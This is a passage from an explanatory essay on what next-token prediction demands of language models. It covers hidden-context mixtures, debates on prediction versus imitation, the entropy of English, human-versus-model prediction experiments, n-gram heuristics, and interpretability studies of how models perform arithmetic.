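In all these passages, the next word depends on something that the text doesn't state, such as how the writer rounds, what a beginner misunderstands, who committed the murder or what Ann believes. Let *z* stand for one possible set of hidden circumstances, including who is writing, with what aim, and what is the case in the world or the story. Then

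p(next token | text so far) = Σ_z p(*z* | text so far) × p(next token | *z*, text so far)

For each possible *z*, the formula multiplies the probability of those circumstances, given the text so far, by the probability of the token under them, then adds up the results.

Suppose Ann's keys are in a box. She finds the drawer empty and asks Ben where they are, and he replies, "In the ..." The next word is "box" with probability 0.9 if he is being honest and 0.05 if he is teasing her. If the text so far makes it 80% likely that he is honest, the probability of "box" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. If the narrator has also mentioned that Ben is trying not to laugh, the chance that he is teasing might be 0.7, and the probability of "box" falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.31.

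Statisticians use the same idea to model text. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) assume that each document begins with a randomly drawn hidden context, such as "friends in a bar", and that every token depends on this context and on recent tokens. If the friends "ordered a ...", the context makes "beer" more likely. Without that context, a predictor might expect a three-course menu. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) goes further and treats both the text so far and the next token as products of hidden concepts, so once the concepts are known, the earlier text gives no further help in predicting the next token.

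The formula is a rule of probability, so it holds whatever *z* is, even the phase of the moon on the day of writing. It therefore does not support premise 3 by itself. The support comes from the passages, in which a few circumstances affect many words at once. For example, if the doctor is guilty, that changes the predictions for the detective's explanation, the doctor's reaction and the nephew's release.

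An ideal predictor must match the sum but need not compute it term by term. For example, a coin might have an unknown probability of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. This bias is the hidden circumstance, and it has infinitely many possible values. Yet an ideal predictor needs only the formula (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2) to give the probability that the next toss is heads. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, that probability is 8/12, or about 0.67.

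Trained networks may work similarly. According to *TabMosaic* (2026), a model trained on examples from many hidden tasks approximates, at its optimum, the average over the tasks that fit its prompt, without explicitly inferring which task it faces. Actual models may not do even this. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that a good average loss does not show that a model predicts this way. It also cites 2024 work in which language models violated a condition that any such averaging must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information.

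### Why one model might reuse its machinery

Language models train on all these kinds of text at once, whereas a network trained on only one kind could learn a method specific to it, such as a way to find totals in laboratory reports or culprits in novels. Predicting the different passages requires some of the same abilities. The doctor's alibi fails because 6:40 plus 50 minutes is later than 7:15, so predicting the novel requires addition, as predicting the laboratory report does. The paper knife is a clue because the doctor knows something that nobody has told him. Noticing this requires keeping track of who knows what, as does predicting where Ann will look and, in part, predicting the forum post.

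One mechanism for tracking what people know takes up fewer parameters than separate mechanisms for novels, gossip and forum posts. A shared mechanism can also learn from every text in which somebody is mistaken, rather than from only one kind of text. This may matter more, because modelling people lowers the loss so little on average. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things". Always predicting "she" instead of guessing between "he" and "she" lowers the loss on that sentence by less than 0.02 bits per character.

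Kong and colleagues prove a mathematical version of this point. If each document had its own hidden context and the documents had no structure in common, a network trained on a large collection could learn to predict a new document no faster than by counting word sequences in that document alone. In their model, training on other documents helps because all documents share basic patterns of language, which the network can learn from the whole collection, while it has to learn the context from each document separately. These shared patterns are mostly short-range, such as the fact that "nice" can follow "the weather was" and "cat" can't. The result could plausibly extend to addition or belief tracking, but the proof does not cover them.

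A network could predict many texts just as well with separate tricks as with a shared method. It can memorise software licences and the endings of business letters because they are nearly the same every time. It can also memorise the answer to 2 + 2 and the culprits in famous novels. A shared method can even get in the way when similar wording calls for different rules. For example, four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so a network that used ordinary addition here would also need to recognise when to subtract 12. If such cases were few, storing the answers would be simpler.

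Branwen compares prediction with everyday actions. People practise common tasks, such as picking up a mug, so often that they can learn a separate method for each. Very rare problems provide too few examples for anything except memorising the answer. General methods are useful between these extremes, where there are many problems that are similar but not too similar. In video game experiments that Branwen cites, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned to solve each one individually and got worse at others, but agents trained on thousands began to succeed on levels they had never seen. Those agents learned from rewards and not from text, so the numbers don't apply to language models, but the results make it plausible that the number of related problems determines whether a network learns separate tricks or a shared method.

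## How hard text is to predict, and how much of the error depends on understanding

Predicting what a writer wrote can be much harder than imitating the writer. An imitator can produce any text the writer might plausibly have written, while a predictor has to give a high probability to the words the writer actually chose. People often assume that a model trained on human writing can at best become as capable as the people who wrote it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) traced this assumption to a confusion between the two tasks.

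### Why predicting can be harder than writing

The difference is clearest where a text gives a result before what produced it, as in the earlier example of a number followed by its prime factors. Yudkowsky gives the same example and another based on hash functions, which turn any text into a short scrambled code. A computer can calculate the hash of a password almost instantly, but for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the password from the hash. Anyone can write a table of hashes followed by their passwords by choosing the passwords first, but to predict the passwords, a model would have to break the hash function. If the two columns were swapped, the model could calculate each hash from its password, so the difficulty comes from the order of the text.

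Ordinary writing can be hard to predict in similar ways. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. An author may also spend days revising an essay, while a model has to predict each word in one pass through its layers.

Yudkowsky's point is that predicting someone's mistakes takes more knowledge of that person than imitating the mistakes does. Suppose someone writes "their" for "there" 5% of the time. An imitator who made this mistake at random 5% of the time would be convincing. A predictor that knows only the overall rate has an average loss of 0.29 bits each time the word comes up. But suppose all the mistakes are in messages sent after midnight, which contain a tenth of the uses of the word, and half of those uses are wrong. A predictor that takes the hour into account has a loss of 1 bit on the late uses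 and none on the rest, or 0.1 bits on average.

Yudkowsky concluded that the models' task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking as people do.

### What survives the criticism

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that this conclusion compares a task with a level of ability. Perfect text prediction is unlimited in difficulty, but so is perfect prediction of what one's eyes will see next, and Kulveit regards predicting sights as part of what human brains do. A fair comparison needs a standard of performance for each task. If the standards are predicting text as well as GPT-4 does and predicting sights and sounds well enough to live as a person, neither task is clearly harder, because people would fail at the first and GPT-4 at the second.

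Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a related point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, which in some sense is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but a player who ignores the encrypted message still wins a third of the time without any special skill. Similarly, a model can predict most of the internet very well while giving almost no probability to the passwords in a table of hashes. We therefore can't infer much about a model that is far from a perfect score from how hard that score is to reach.

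Kulveit accepted a narrower claim, that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* took this to be its real argument. A model that predicted experimental results better than any scientist would have a lower loss on scientific papers than one that predicted them only as well as the authors could. This supports premise 4, that training rewards every improvement in prediction. It leaves premise 5 open, because training may not produce an ability that it would reward.

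Christiano also asked whether a model does its best thinking *in order to* predict people or *by* predicting them. One could test this on existing models by comparing two methods: having a model predict how a news story will turn out, and having it predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the story. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying reasoning steps that people have written down. Christiano expected models to stop relying on this eventually, but thought that AI could transform the world well before then.

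### Models that outperform their teachers

One of Yudkowsky's readers predicted that a model trained on human chess games would learn only to play human chess, and that Stockfish, a program designed to win, would beat it easily. Players' ratings make chess a good test of such claims. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of online games. The networks never saw a board and nobody told them the rules. One network learned only from the games of players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

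The researchers then had the networks play Stockfish at several levels. The first two networks reached ratings of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from, but the third did not surpass the best players it had learned from.

The first two networks owed their success to a low "temperature", a setting that makes the program nearly always choose the most probable move instead of drawing moves in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% divide evenly among four different mistakes. A perfect predictor gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.15. If the program draws moves from these probabilities, it plays the best move 40% of the time, but if it always picks the most probable move, it plays the most common choice among players and never makes a mistake in this position.

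Zhang and colleagues prove that some such step is necessary in their basic setting, where each player is equally likely to have made the move in any given position. A perfect predictor's probabilities are then the average of the players' probabilities, and choosing moves according to that average can't give better results than the best player gets.

The vote also fails if most players make the same mistake, so the training games must contain varied errors. In positions common enough to measure, players rated up to 1500 varied their moves less than weaker groups did, which may explain why the third network failed. Low temperature helped the first network mostly by avoiding occasional serious blunders. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

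This is a different advantage from the one Yudkowsky described. The low-temperature player predicts the original players less accurately than the network it came from, because it gives almost no probability to mistakes they often make. Its success depends on how the program uses the predictions, and the prediction objective doesn't reward playing well. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model could find solutions that no human expert could find.

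*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified two other ways a model can outperform its sources. The study used simulated experts to write about invented people and places, so that the models could not have learned the facts elsewhere. Voting also worked here. When 100 experts each got only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, a model answered over 80% of questions correctly.

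The second way, called selection, works even when non-experts share the same misconceptions, as long as people write more often about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 10% of the time on the other's, and each writes 90% of the text on their own subject. A perfect predictor of their combined writing gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on both subjects, while each writer averages only 0.5 across the two. This advantage comes from estimating who is likely to be writing, which a good predictor has to do anyway, and doesn't require a change of temperature.

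The third way is to combine facts known by different experts. One expert might know which country a singer comes from, and another might know that country's capital. On questions that required two experts' knowledge, a model with 1 billion parameters got 34% right, compared with 20% for shortcuts based on which names and relations occur together. It needed 80,000 training examples of combined facts that individual experts did know. Its score rose above 60% when it wrote down the intermediate answer first, because it could then find one expert's fact at a time. So models can go beyond their individual sources by combining facts, but in this experiment that was much harder than voting or selection.

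### From letter frequencies to reasoning

Even if training keeps rewarding improvement, the reward for understanding may be very small. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes what a network learns as its loss falls and gives a rough loss figure for each stage. Shannon calculated or estimated comparable figures for English written with only 26 letters and a space.

| What the predictor uses | *The Scaling Hypothesis*, bits per character | Shannon, bits per character |
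|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 4.76 |
| How common letters and spaces are | about 5 | 4.03 |
| Which words exist | 3 to 4 | 2.14, from word frequencies |
| Which words tend to appear together | under 3 | |
| Word order, so that sentences start to make sense | about 2 | |
| Consistent pronouns and imitation of genres | 1 to 2 | |
| Everything a person knows | about 0.7 | between 0.6 and 1.3, with 100 letters of context |

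The two columns differ partly because Branwen starts from 256 possible byte values and Shannon from 27 symbols. Branwen's figures also describe a network partway through training, while Shannon's upper rows give the entropy left after a predictor has made the best possible use of each kind of statistic. In both columns, most of the fall comes from spelling and vocabulary. Branwen estimates that a model has removed about 6 of its original 8 bits by the time it can write a sentence like "Jefferson was President after Washington", and it may still put the names in the wrong order.

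Errors that depend on understanding can add very little to the average loss. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that predicts a pronoun after "because" but cannot choose between "he" and "she" gives "she" a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 1 bit on that word. A model that understands the sentence has a loss close to zero. The sentence is about 70 characters long, so the difference is about 0.014 bits per character. If only one sentence in a hundred contained such a choice, the average difference would be 0.00014 bits per character. Branwen thinks that later errors, such as calling a character dead ten sentences after saying that she is alive, affect the average even less.

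Branwen claims that the last small improvements in prediction take the most intelligence, or that "the last bits are deepest". The mistakes left at that stage are about who is alive, what happens to ice cream in a freezer or what a schemer at a dinner party wants. Similarly, people make millions of small decisions about as well as each other, but a single bad one can put someone in prison, so a slight improvement in average decision-making could matter a great deal.

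A model probably won't get the last possible improvements without understanding, but much of the loss at that stage has nothing to do with understanding. Schürmann and Grassberger (2007), in *The predictability of letters in written english*, found that the first letter of a word carries roughly four to five times as much entropy as a letter deep inside it. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which word comes next, and often several words would do. If a writer is equally likely to call a house "big" or "large", even a perfect predictor has a loss of 1 bit on that word, the same as the model that was guessing Janelle's pronoun.

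Sivan and Tsodyks (2024), in *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*, try to separate information about meaning from information about phrasing. They note that people who read a story mostly keep its meaning and ignore its exact phrasing, so they use language models to measure bits of meaning per clause instead of bits per character. Ordinary loss includes both kinds of information. A model can lower it by learning an author's favourite adjectives or by working out what the characters want, so a small improvement late in training may come from either.

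### The entropy of English

The figure of 0.7 bits per character matters because Branwen's account uses human prediction as its target. It is near the bottom of the range Shannon obtained by having a person guess each letter until they got it right. With 100 letters of context, the person guessed 80 out of 100 letters correctly on the first try.

The range is wide because guesses show the order in which the guesser ranks the options, but not the probability of each. Suppose a guesser is right on the first guess 80% of the time and otherwise on the second. The guesser might be 80% sure of one option and 20% of another for every letter, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits per letter. Alternatively, 60% of letters might be certain and the other 40% even choices between two options, which gives 0.4 bits. Both cases would produce the same record of guesses, and Shannon's formulas for the upper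 and lower bounds give exactly these two values.

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, got around this by having people bet on the next symbol at 27-for-1 odds. Someone who puts half of their money on the right symbol then has 13.5 times as much, and someone who puts a tenth on it has 2.7 times as much. The growth of the money therefore shows the probability the person gave to the right symbol. According to *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026), which repeated Shannon's experiment in Ukrainian, spreading percentages over 27 options severely strains participants, so later researchers have mostly returned to guessing.

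Shannon's range estimates the entropy of the text, so 0.7 bits is not a measured human score. A person's loss may be higher than any figure in the range. Chinchilla's loss on Wikipedia was already slightly below 0.7, at 0.66 bits per byte, although the model had probably memorised some of the articles.

Shannon suspected that structure across paragraphs and chapters would make English even more predictable, but he could not measure this. Scheibner and colleagues did, using four open models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They calculated the loss on the next token after contexts of different lengths and converted it to bits per character. On web pages, the loss with 100 characters of context was within Shannon's range, and it was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, or several pages. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. Poems were harder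 to predict, and the loss on them seemed to level off.

The researchers had trained one of the four models themselves, so they could track how it changed during training. Its loss with short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss with long contexts improved much more slowly. This supports Branwen's account, in which a network learns spelling and common phrases first and relationships between distant parts of a text last.

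Using long-range structure to predict text doesn't always require understanding. As the context grew, the models became almost certain about an increasing share of tokens, which explained about half of the fall in their average uncertainty. Documents that repeat a company's full name or a legal notice could have this effect, and a model can predict repetitions by copying. Following a plot over several pages would also lower the loss, and the average curve doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from that and how much from copying.

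Scheibner and colleagues consider another explanation, in which a hidden topic influences every word in a document, so distant words are related through the topic rather than directly. Each topic is like a bag containing a different mixture of words. The loss would keep falling because more text makes it easier for the model to identify which bag the words come from.

If this explanation is right, the loss should stop falling once the model has identified the bag. On web pages it was still falling at 10,000 characters, so the words from a single bag would need to have an entropy of less than half a bit per character. For a typical word of four or five letters and a space, that is under 3 bits, about the same as a choice among seven equally likely words. Knowing that an article is about sailing does not narrow down the next word nearly that much, even with the help of local grammar. The hidden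 "topic" would have to include far more, perhaps the particular events, the writer's opinions and the style. It would then resemble the hidden circumstances in the previous section, and identifying it would require much of the same modelling of the world and the writer.

Zhong and colleagues propose that the entropy of text comes largely from how its meaning is organised. They had a language model divide each story into up to four meaningful parts, then divide those parts again, producing a tree that ends in single words or small groups of words. They also modelled texts as splitting at random into at most four parts at each step. This model has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the loss of 2.56 that they measured for a language model on Reddit stories. Children's stories fit trees with fewer branches and had a lower loss, while poetry fit trees with more branches and had a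 higher loss. The pattern across genres is interesting, but the close numerical match is hard to interpret because a tree records where a text divides, not which words it contains, so the two entropies could measure different things.

### People and small models at the same game

Branwen asks how anyone could deny that a model understands everything if it predicted the next character as well as a person "for every string". But researchers measure average performance across strings, so we need to know whether a model that predicts as well as a person on average also understands as well as a person.

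*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on passages from web pages. Sixty people repeatedly guessed the next token and then saw the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right on average. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same material. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, did better than all sixty people. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their scores stayed between 26% and 32%.

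Some of this gap comes from the format, because tokens were unfamiliar to the players, who had not studied how the tokenizer splits words. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. They do not know how much of that reduction was due to tokenization, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models may know better than people do.

Choosing the single best token is also a different task from assigning probabilities. A person might know that "nurse", "doctor" and "teacher" are all plausible and still choose the wrong one. In a second game, 54 people saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and rated how likely each was to be real, from 1% to 99%. Sampling the alternatives this way let the researchers estimate a person's loss without asking for a probability for each of 50,000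 tokens. People again did worse than the small GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters. But the estimate relied on only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and overconfident people get a high loss even when they understand the text.

The most plausible explanation of the results is still that small models are better than people at this game. But the same players could follow a web article, summarise it and notice a contradiction, and they write more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor needs to know how likely all of them are. Predicting web pages also requires knowing many names, formats and common phrases, perhaps more than a person can remember.

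Later work has continued to find that models predict text better than people. *Entropy of Ukrainian* reports a significant advantage for modern models, and *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) makes the same point in its title. Exact comparisons remain difficult because psychologists usually estimate human predictions by counting how many people complete a sentence with each word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), which gives the example "He hated bees and feared encountering a ...", compares such counts with the predictions of models of different sizes.

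*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) notes that this method can't reliably estimate low probabilities. If one person in a thousand would give a certain answer, a survey of 100 people will miss it about 90% of the time. The answer's estimated probability would then be zero, and people's calculated loss on a text that used it would be infinite.

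People read expected words faster, so reading times offer another way to compare models with people. Among weaker models, those that predict text better also match human reading times better. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, beyond a certain point, further improvement makes the match worse. One possible reason is that large models remember far more than readers do, both from training and from earlier in the text. A lower loss therefore does not necessarily mean that a model's expectations are more like a person's.

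### Why the average hides understanding

A small model can have a lower average loss than a person because the average weights every token equally. Suppose that 99% of tokens depend on spelling, common phrases and general knowledge, and that the model's loss on each is 0.5 bits lower than the person's. On the other 1%, which depend on understanding the text, its loss is 5 bits higher. The model's average loss is then lower by 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.445 bits per token, even though it does much worse than the person on every token in that 1%.

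A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of ..." People see this as a question about Kenya. But the training loss gives predicting "rainy" after "It was a" the same weight as predicting "Kenya", even though knowing geography can't determine that the word is "rainy". Models could be better than people at predicting nearly all text and still be worse at the small part that people use to judge intelligence.

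This weakens Branwen's benchmark without refuting the argument for it. A model that matched a person on *every* string would get Janelle's pronoun, the contents of the freezer and the dinner-party plot right. An average of 0.7 bits per character does not guarantee that, because superhuman knowledge of phrases and names can compensate for failures elsewhere. A high average loss doesn't prove poor understanding either, since the human players understood the text and still had high losses.

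Average loss is still useful for tracking a model through training, or for forecasting how it will improve with size and data. To find out whether a model understands something specific, researchers have to look at the tokens that depend on that understanding and change the text so that simpler cues no longer give the answer. They could, for instance, replace Janelle with a man, leave the rest of the sentence alone and check whether the model now predicts "he". If it does, its loss on that word will be about one bit lower than if it had guessed between "he" and "she" at random, a difference far too small to notice in an average over the whole internet.

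## Shallow rules, how far they go and where they fail

A model that predicts "she" in the sentence about Janelle's ice cream may be tracking who is eating, or it may have learned only that "she" often follows "Janelle". The second would be a shallow rule, which uses surface features of a text, such as which words tend to occur together, without tracking what the text is about. If shallow rules could predict nearly everything predictable in text, premise 3 would lose most of its force, because very little would require a model of the world to predict.

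Shallow rules fall between memorised answers and general procedures, as addition shows. A model that has memorised "36 + 59 = 95" can repeat it, but this doesn't help with 37 + 59. The school procedure of adding column by column and carrying works for numbers of any length. A shallow rule, such as "if the last digits are 6 and 9, the answer ends in 5", applies to sums the model has never seen but gives only part of the answer. Shallow rules about words are similarly limited, working in many contexts but failing in others.

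### Predicting a word by counting

The best-known shallow rules use n-grams, which are sequences of *n* words. Suppose a children's story has reached the words "At sunset the tired dog" and the next word is "slept". A 4-gram model would predict it as follows, with invented counts:

1. Keep the last three words, "the tired dog", and ignore everything before them.
2. Find every place where these three words occur in the training text. Say there are 40.
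3. Count what comes next. Say "slept" follows 18 times, "barked" 4 times and other words 18 times.
4. Divide by the total. "Slept" gets a probability of 18/40 = 0.45 and "barked" gets 0.10.

The loss on "slept" is then 1.15 bits. If "the tired dog" never occurs in the training text, the model can "back off" to places where "tired dog" occurs, then to "dog" alone, and finally to how common each word is overall. If a wasp had just stung the dog in an earlier sentence, the prediction would stay the same.

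*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) considers more flexible rules, which can also skip a word or accept any word in its place. For example, a rule can pool the counts for "the tired dog", "the brown dog" and "the furry dog", which helps if the adjective has little effect on the next word.

### Why counting runs out

A longer context would include the wasp, but long sequences of words rarely occur twice. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 sequences of five tokens, while the 6 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining text can contain at most 6 × 10^12 of them. Most of the possible sequences are gibberish, but as sequences get longer, even the sensible ones become far too numerous to write down. Nguyen notes that most contexts in a set of test documents are unique.

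The same problem is easier to calculate for addition. There are about 10^(2*n*) pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so a table of two-digit sums needs about 10,000 entries. A table of ten-digit sums needs 10^20, which is more than ten million times the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining text. The procedure taught in school hardly grows as the numbers get longer. It needs 200 cases, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry, and an instruction to move one column to the left and repeat.

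This rules out a complete table, but it doesn't show that a network must learn the procedure. A large collection of partial rules might give the right answer nearly every time. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers in roughly this way. For 36 + 59, one pathway through the network estimates that the answer is near 92, and another uses the last digits to determine that it ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. So a hundred last-digit rules and some rough estimates can replace a table with 10,000 entries.

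Longer sums are harder because language models normally write the leftmost digit first, and that digit may depend on a carry from further right. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), the models it tested decided whether to carry by using only the next column. If the two digits there add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there isn't. A total of 9 is uncertain, because a carry from the column after that would make it 10. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so the rule can't determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

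A rule that looks only one column to the right can't determine the carry when the digits there add up to 9, as 10 of the 100 possible pairs do. A model that used this rule and guessed at random in those cases would be right on about 95% of the digits where this can happen. It would get about 90% of three-digit sums entirely right, but only about 38% of 20-digit sums. With three numbers to add, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2, and the share of columns that leave it uncertain doubles to 20%. *The Lookahead Limitation* found that models' accuracy on sums of several numbers fell just as the one-column rule predicts.

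### How closely simple rules match language models

To find out how well rules based on counting match a transformer's predictions on ordinary text, Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. For each token of 100 new stories, Nguyen compared the network's most probable next token with the predictions of various n-gram rules. The table gives the percentage of tokens on which they agreed. The last column gives results for a larger network trained on Wikipedia.

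| Longest context a rule may use | TinyStories, back-off rule | TinyStories, best rule for each token | Wikipedia, back-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 30.0% | 30.0% | 24.3% |
| 3 tokens | 48.7% | 55.0% | 42.9% |
| 5 tokens | 54.6% | 69.6% | 43.7% |
| 7 tokens | 56.7% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The best rules agreed with the network on 79% of tokens in TinyStories and 68% in Wikipedia. But Nguyen chose the best rule separately for each token, from several hundred candidates, after seeing the network's probabilities. The back-off rule, which is fixed in advance, agreed on only 57% and 44%. On Wikipedia, using more than three tokens of context barely improved it, probably because longer sequences recur too rarely for the counts to be useful.

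Nguyen says the best rules describe the network's predictions but don't explain them. After "Roxy loved to", for example, the network and the best rule both predict "play", while the story continues with "climb". The rule reproduces the network's mistake, but the method doesn't show in advance which rule will fit.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared probabilities instead of top choices. They tested more than 1,400 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For words in sentences that were not in the training data, they tried to reproduce each model's log-probabilities from how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words. A weighted sum of these three measures accounted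 for up to 98% of the variation in log-probability between words.

That figure comes from early in training, when the models' predictions mostly followed word frequency. The share peaked at between 86% and 98%, depending on the model, then fell sharply. It levelled off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters and fell furthest in the largest ones, though never below 50%. By then the largest models were also doing better than smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the largest models' predictions had begun to reflect more complex cues.

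Three simple measures account for half of the variation, but this is weak evidence about how the models work. A perfect predictor's probabilities would also correlate with word frequency, because common words are more likely to come next. The models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts justified, which is better evidence of a shallow rule.

Rules that match the network on most words can still differ from it often over the length of a text. If the 21% of predictions that don't match in TinyStories were scattered at random, the network and the best rules would make the same choices throughout a 20-token sentence less than 1% of the time. The mismatches are probably not random, though, because Nguyen found that rules fit best where networks from five separate training runs made similar predictions. The mismatches could easily include the culprit's name and other words that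 require more than counting, and the overall percentage, like an average loss, would hardly show whether the network got those words right.

### What researchers found inside networks

Arithmetic is a better test because researchers know the right answer to every sum and can vary one digit at a time. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that four base models use for arithmetic. They replaced each component's activity, one at a time, with its activity on a different sum and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, a few components copy the numbers to the end of the prompt, and neurons in the second half of the network then build the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the layer, are enough to do this.

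The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. When the model calculates 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron is active because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to the remainder after division by some number, or to patterns in the digits. None of them has to single out 158, because the model chooses it when their combined effect raises its score above that of every other number.

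Disabling all the neurons of one type supported this account. Accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. The model's mistakes also seemed to come from too little combined support for the correct answer rather than from a missing rule. Sums it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than sums it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising individual sums or following a single algorithm.

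The rules work across different ways of writing a calculation. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a core of neurons that served all three formats. When Llama-3-8B solved an addition or subtraction in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors. But the answer forms in these neurons, so the copying may only have transferred a finished answer.

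*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes something much closer to a single method. It proposes that models represent numbers as positions on several circles and add them like turning the hand of a clock. To add 4 to 18 on a dial with 10 positions, the hand moves from 8 to 2, so the answer ends in 2. A dial with 50 positions narrows the answer to 22 or 72, and one with 100 positions leaves only 22.

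In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses such dials even for questions that aren't about numbers. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later turns 14 into February. It uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Disabling them reduced its accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons of that type in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

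The researchers also copied the model's activity from questions about months into ordinary sums, which made the model output the hidden total, such as 14. This worked even for many questions the model had answered wrongly, because it had often found the right total but failed to convert it into a month.

This is the best evidence against a bag of tricks, because one mechanism handles several kinds of question. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Two of the 28 neurons respond to whether the total is odd or even, which Nikankin and colleagues would count as a heuristic. Conversely, about four-fifths of the labels that Naganna and colleagues gave to Llama-3-8B's addition neurons describe the result rather than the numbers being added. A neuron can't respond to a result between 150 and 180 unless some part of the network has already combined the two numbers. Many partial rules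 that fit together this well begin to look like a procedure, at least for small numbers.

### Carrying

A procedure for adding numbers of any length also needs to carry, and the evidence that models have such a procedure is much weaker. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, as a column-by-column method would require. But *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports that nobody has found a circuit that changes a digit and correctly updates the resulting carry while leaving the rest of the sum unchanged.

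Dalton studied addition in post-trained versions of Olmo 3. A probe, a small model trained to read information from a network's activity, could detect the carries. Dalton then tried to switch a carry on or off inside the network, using pairs of sums in which this should change exactly one digit of the answer. The most successful method produced the expected answer in 1.6% of cases in one version and 12.5% in another. The failures do not show that the models never use the carry, because it might be spread across the network in a way these methods miss.

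In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model might have a continuous estimate of the carry instead of a definite one. They found signs of this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when they gave it sums of three ten-digit numbers. The carry is the whole-number part of the ideal estimate, which is the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on.

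In 147 + 255, the tens and units add up to 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 hundreds, so 1 is carried into the first digit. In 147 + 252, they add up to 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, so nothing is carried. A network whose estimates of these totals were off by 0.05 would get most sums right without following the school procedure, but it could easily confuse these two. Each additional column in a row that adds up to 9 makes the gap between carrying and not carrying about ten times smaller. Qwen3-4B made most of its mistakes where the estimate was close to a whole number, and they were typically off by one.

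### Rare and altered cases

A large enough collection of partial rules would give the same answers as a general method on every ordinary test. Nikankin and colleagues note that heuristics can be enough to predict legal moves in a board game such as Othello, but that no heuristic for arithmetic is likely to cover every possible sum. To distinguish partial rules from a general method, researchers need test cases that are rare in the training text or that differ from it in a way that affects the rules but not the method.

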